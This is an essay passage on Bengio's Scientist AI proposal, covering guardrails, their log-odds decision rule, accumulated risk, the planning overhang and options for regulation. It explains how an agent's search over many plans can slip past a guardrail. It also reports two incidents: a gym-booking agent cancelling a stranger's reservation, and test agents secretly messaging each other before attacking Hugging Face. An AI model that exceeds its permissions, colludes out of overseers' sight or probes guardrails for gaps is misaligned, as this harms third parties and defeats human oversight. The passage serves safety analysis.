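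This kind of misuse could do enormous damage. Stuxnet, the malicious program that wrecked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no goals of its own, and the people who built it supplied all of the strategy. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that a small group using AI to seize power was probably more likely than people losing control of AI, partly because the Scientist AI now seemed to offer a way to avoid losing control. A predictor without goals would not protect against such a group, since it would estimate which measures were most likely to keep the group in power. People who direct an AI system by hand have to coordinate, which takes time and leaves traces for investigators, but handing the work to a scaffold removes much of that limit.

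A bad goal in the scaffold is easier to fix. If the council's program scored only the high street, anyone who read the code could see that the village was missing, and the council could add it in minutes. But the villagers would probably notice the problem first, and they may not have access to the code or any say over it.

A goal in the component's weights is the hardest to find, because the component might answer accurately almost all the time. The council couldn't remove such a goal by editing its program. The developer could retrain the component, though the models that learned to choose option A kept some of that tendency after retraining. Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent only harmful goals in the weights, not the other kinds.

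Systems built from language models don't always fit into one row. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked an AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by removing the first person on the list, which moved its user to third, and then couldn't undo the cancellation. The user set the goal but hadn't asked for anyone to lose their place. The gym could fix the booking system, and the developer could train the model not to do such things, but neither change would make the other unnecessary.

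### Limits on what the public can ask

LawZero expects to restrict access to its predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that a public version may need only two limits. Users could ask questions only in the form that training reserves for facts, and couldn't ask how agents would behave. A second copy of the system could enforce these limits and block other questions if answering them would probably cause significant harm.

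The ban on questions about agents stops a user from getting a plan by asking what an agent would do. For example, the factual answer to "What would an expert burglar do to get into this house?" is a plan for breaking in. A predictor that returns only probabilities can't write the plan out, but the user could still get it in pieces by asking how likely the burglar would be to start with the back window, then how likely each possible next step would be.

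The ban would also rule out much of what makes a predictor useful. A council couldn't ask how many people would leave their homes after a flood warning, and a doctor couldn't ask whether patients would finish a course of tablets. Fornasiere and colleagues give "Will implementing this policy decrease carbon emissions?" as one example of a useful question, and the answer depends on how drivers and companies respond. A narrower ban might cover only questions about what a skilled person would do to achieve a goal, but a user could often reword these to avoid the ban.

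More importantly, the ban still allows the main way of turning a non-agent into an agent. The delivery program, for example, asked only factual questions about actions and their results. Bengio described the same kind of conversion to 80,000 Hours.

Limiting the number of questions might do more to prevent this. A program that compares 1,000 gate plans every ten minutes needs 144,000 answers a day, far more than any person would ask for by hand. But a chemist screening a million compounds for a new medicine would run into the same limit. The company would then need to know who its users were and what they were doing, so getting access would be more like buying dangerous chemicals for a laboratory than using a search engine.

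### How a guardrail decides

A guardrail checks each action just before it happens. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, developers first specify a harmful event, such as a flood in the village. The system then goes through these steps:

1. The scaffold proposes an action, such as opening the upper gate.
2. The predictor estimates the probability of the harm if the action goes ahead, $p_1$.
3. It also estimates the probability of the harm if the system withholds the action, $p_0$.
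4. The guardrail calculates how much the action would raise the log-odds of the harm.
5. If the increase is at or above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action.

The increase is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

and the guardrail treats a negative result as zero.

Suppose the village has a 0.01 chance of flooding if the gate stays shut and a 0.03 chance if it opens. The log-odds are −4.60 and −3.48, so opening the gate raises them by about 1.12. A threshold of 0.7 allows the odds to roughly double, but opening the gate triples them, so the guardrail blocks the action. It would have allowed the action if the risk with the gate open had been just under 0.02.

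Because log-odds measure relative changes, the rule can give surprising results:

| Risk if withheld | Risk if allowed | Increase in log-odds | Decision at a threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.41 | Allow |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.12 | Block |
| 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 1.10 | Block |
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.61 | Allow |

The guardrail blocks the third action, which raises the risk by two in a million, but allows the fourth, which raises it by 15 percentage points. Bengio and colleagues set a floor on the probabilities to keep the log-odds finite, and this can also stop the guardrail from blocking the third action. With a floor of 0.00001, both of that action's probabilities would count as 0.00001, so the increase would be zero. The fourth action is more worrying, but developers could address it by adding a separate limit on the absolute increase in risk.

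The definition of harm matters just as much. Suppose opening the gate cuts the high street's chance of flooding from 0.50 to 0.05. A guardrail that counts only floods in the village would still keep the gate shut. If harm meant a flood in either place, and the two risks were independent, opening the gate would lower the chance of harm from about 0.51 to 0.08, so the guardrail would allow it. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice and say that other situations need separate analysis. For an agent in charge of flood defences, doing nothing is often dangerous, so somebody has to specify a safe default action.

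### How small risks add up

A guardrail can make every decision correctly and still let too much risk through. Suppose each gate movement has an independent 0.00001 chance of flooding the village. After 10,000 movements, the chance of at least one flood is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.095$$

or about 9.5%. A program that moves the gates every ten minutes gets there in ten weeks.

The guardrail would allow each of these movements. If the village had a 0.01 chance of flooding for other reasons, one movement would raise the log-odds by only about 0.001. All 10,000 together would raise them by about 2.4, more than three times the threshold of 0.7 for a single action. The total would reach that threshold after about 1,000 movements, or one week.

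Checking more carefully doesn't solve this. Suppose the damage shows up only later, as when each movement may weaken a bank that gives way in spring. The starting risk for each new decision then includes the risk from all earlier movements. By the end, another movement would raise the log-odds by only about 0.0001, so later movements look even safer than the first.

Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish the threshold for one answer from that for everything the system does. They suggest dividing the total threshold between the answers or keeping a running budget. If the council divided 0.7 equally between 10,000 movements, each would get 0.00007, and the guardrail would block them all. A running budget would allow a week of normal operation and then stop the gates. Neither would help the council much, so it would probably have to make each movement safer, move the gates less often or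 accept a higher total.

The 9.5% figure also depends on the risks being independent. If all 10,000 risks came from one fault that was either present from the start or absent, the chance of any flood would be only 0.00001, but if the fault were present, every movement would cause a flood.

Some actions are dangerous only in combination. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of making an illegal drug, where each step may be innocuous by itself. A guardrail that checks only the current step would miss the danger. Bengio and colleagues allow the predictor to take earlier questions into account. This should help as long as all the steps go through the same system, but someone could spread them over several accounts or companies.

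### When an agent searches for gaps in the guardrail

So far, we have assumed that the guardrail's mistakes are unrelated to which actions the scaffold proposes. That assumption can fail when an agent generates many plans. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. If an agent submits 5,000 different harmful plans and the errors are independent, the chance that the guardrail approves at least one is about 99.3%.

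Whenever harmful plans score well, an agent's ordinary search for the highest-scoring plan that the guardrail will accept has the same effect as a deliberate attempt to defeat the guardrail. Stopping the agent after five refusals would reduce the chance that the guardrail accepts a harmful plan to about 0.5%. But an honest agent could also trigger five false alarms over a long task, so people would have to review the refusals and decide whether it should continue.

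In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio proposed two further remedies. The guardrail could estimate how reliable each of its answers is and reject a plan when that estimate is low. Developers could also train the agent and the guardrail together as one network, so that training doesn't push the agent towards plans that the guardrail misjudges. He called the completely adversarial case, in which somebody else trains an agent to beat the guardrail, "hopeless".

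This complicates LawZero's short-term plan, which is to use its predictor as a guardrail on other companies' agents. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues presented such guardrails as a pragmatic way to manage the risk if society builds powerful agents anyway. Those companies probably won't deliberately train their agents to get past the guardrail, but they could do so by accident if they use records of what it blocked to make their agents more successful. They could reduce that risk by keeping the guardrail's decisions out of their training data.

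### The planning overhang

According to an argument that appeared on AI safety forums in 2024, capable planners without goals could make the future more dangerous. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Language models are becoming very good at planning and forecasting, but they don't pursue goals of their own.
2. People will eventually build agents that do pursue goals competently.
3. Those agents will be able to use the planners.
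4. The first such agents will therefore be much more powerful than they would have been if planning and agency had developed together.

Unused planning ability is called the "planning overhang", by analogy with spare computing power that a new program can use at once. The argument's surprising conclusion was that researchers should speed up work on agents and slow down work on planners, so that the first competent agents would have less planning ability to draw on.

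It also implies that some safety work could backfire by helping agents more than people. Suppose people can plan at level 60 on some scale, and research that makes planners more reliable raises the planners from 40 to 60. People would gain little, because they could already plan that well, but an agent that depended on the planner would gain 20 points. A later improvement from 60 to 80 would help both people and the agent.

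*The Agency Overhang*, an essay written soon after the release of GPT-4, starts from a similar worry but gives the opposite advice. It argues that rushing to build agents would only make people less safe, because the powerful models already exist. It recommends pausing large training runs and studying weak agents carefully before building stronger ones. This advice seems better, because speeding up agents would bring the danger forward to make it smaller later, and nobody knows how much smaller it would be.

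Some forum readers also questioned whether people will inevitably build dangerous agents. Scientists haven't produced human clones, for example, although many might find doing so interesting. One suggestion was to ban agents trained to maximise a goal and meet the demand for agents with language models in scaffolds. That would make the goals easier to find and edit, but a language model in a scaffold can still be a capable agent with a harmful goal.

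Another reply is that people can use planners too. If the council, the police and the guardrail can use the same predictor as a hostile agent, the forecasts help both sides. The overhang is most dangerous when the agent can use the planner faster than people can, or when a single successful attack is enough, so people have to prevent every one.

The argument's starting point is now out of date. Leading models did not seem very agentic in 2024, but one can now plan a task and work on it for 30 hours. Developers made much of this progress gradually, over many models and scaffolds, so people had some warning. The argument now applies better to the Scientist AI, which would be a deliberate attempt to build a very capable predictor and keep it out of agents. Anyone who stole its weights would need only a scaffold to turn it into an agent. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero next wants to build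 an agent from its predictor, with similar guarantees. This might reduce demand for less safe agents, but it wouldn't stop a thief from building one.

### Rules for agents, models and deployments

Governments could regulate agents, capable models or the systems that people deploy. Each approach misses something.

| What the rule covers | Example | What it could prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
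| Agents | Only non-agentic designs in high-stakes fields | Harm from models with learned goals | A predictor that somebody puts in a loop |
| Capable models | A pause in large training runs | Misuse and a growing planning overhang | A weaker model with dangerous permissions |
| Deployments | Checks on the whole system before it acts | Bad scores, excessive permissions and poor monitoring | Private use of stolen or freely available models |

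United Nations University's *Beyond AGI*, an article about the 2025 proposal for a Scientist AI, lists recommendations that governments require non-agentic designs for high-stakes uses such as healthcare and finance, and that treaties prevent anyone from developing agentic superintelligence unilaterally. It is hard to decide whether such a requirement should apply to the AI component or the whole system. A bank could buy a predictor that estimates whether borrowers will repay, then write a program that sets interest rates, watches the results and adjusts. The bank would then be running an agent even though the predictor met the requirement. If the rule covered the whole system, it might also ban automated services that nobody worries about, much as a strict definition of "agent" includes a route planner.

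Rules about capable models avoid that problem because they apply whether or not the model has goals, so they are the most direct response to misuse and to the planning overhang. But they also restrict harmless uses of the same models, and they may not cover a weaker model that has been given too much freedom. Canceling a stranger's reservation, as the gym agent did, doesn't require an unusually capable model.

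In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio outlined a treaty under which countries developing advanced AI would agree to use methods with strong safety assurances, share the benefits, and not use the AI to dominate others. The promise not to dominate matters because a government could build a perfectly honest predictor and still use it against its neighbours or its own citizens. It would also be the hardest promise to check, since economic and political domination don't require any particular kind of AI system.

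Lu and Bengio concentrate on the deployed system. Before an important action, separate checks would cover its likely consequences, whether the system has permission and whether it is acting on the right target. The software around the model could then allow the action, ask for a new plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback. A separate monitor would receive copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel, so that the agent couldn't interfere with the monitor. They also want organisations and countries to record evidence about failures in compatible forms, because no single country will have enough of it.

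They recognise that what counts as "the system" can change. A model and its guardrail might pass every check, but if a company then used the pair as a component of a larger system, that system would need its own checks. Similarly, in the two-town example, each town's system could pass its own inspection, and only an inspection of the whole river would find the problem.

Rules about deployments also have to cover what happens before release. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that agents in a cybersecurity test had reached the public internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Lu and Bengio, agents that should have worked independently had been leaving each other messages through a shared software service since May. Some 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 helped attack Hugging Face. OpenAI staff noticed some of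 the communication in late May but didn't recognise the wider risk, and the tests continued until security monitoring prompted a broader investigation on 19 July. The agents were still in testing, so a rule that took effect only at public release would not have applied to them.
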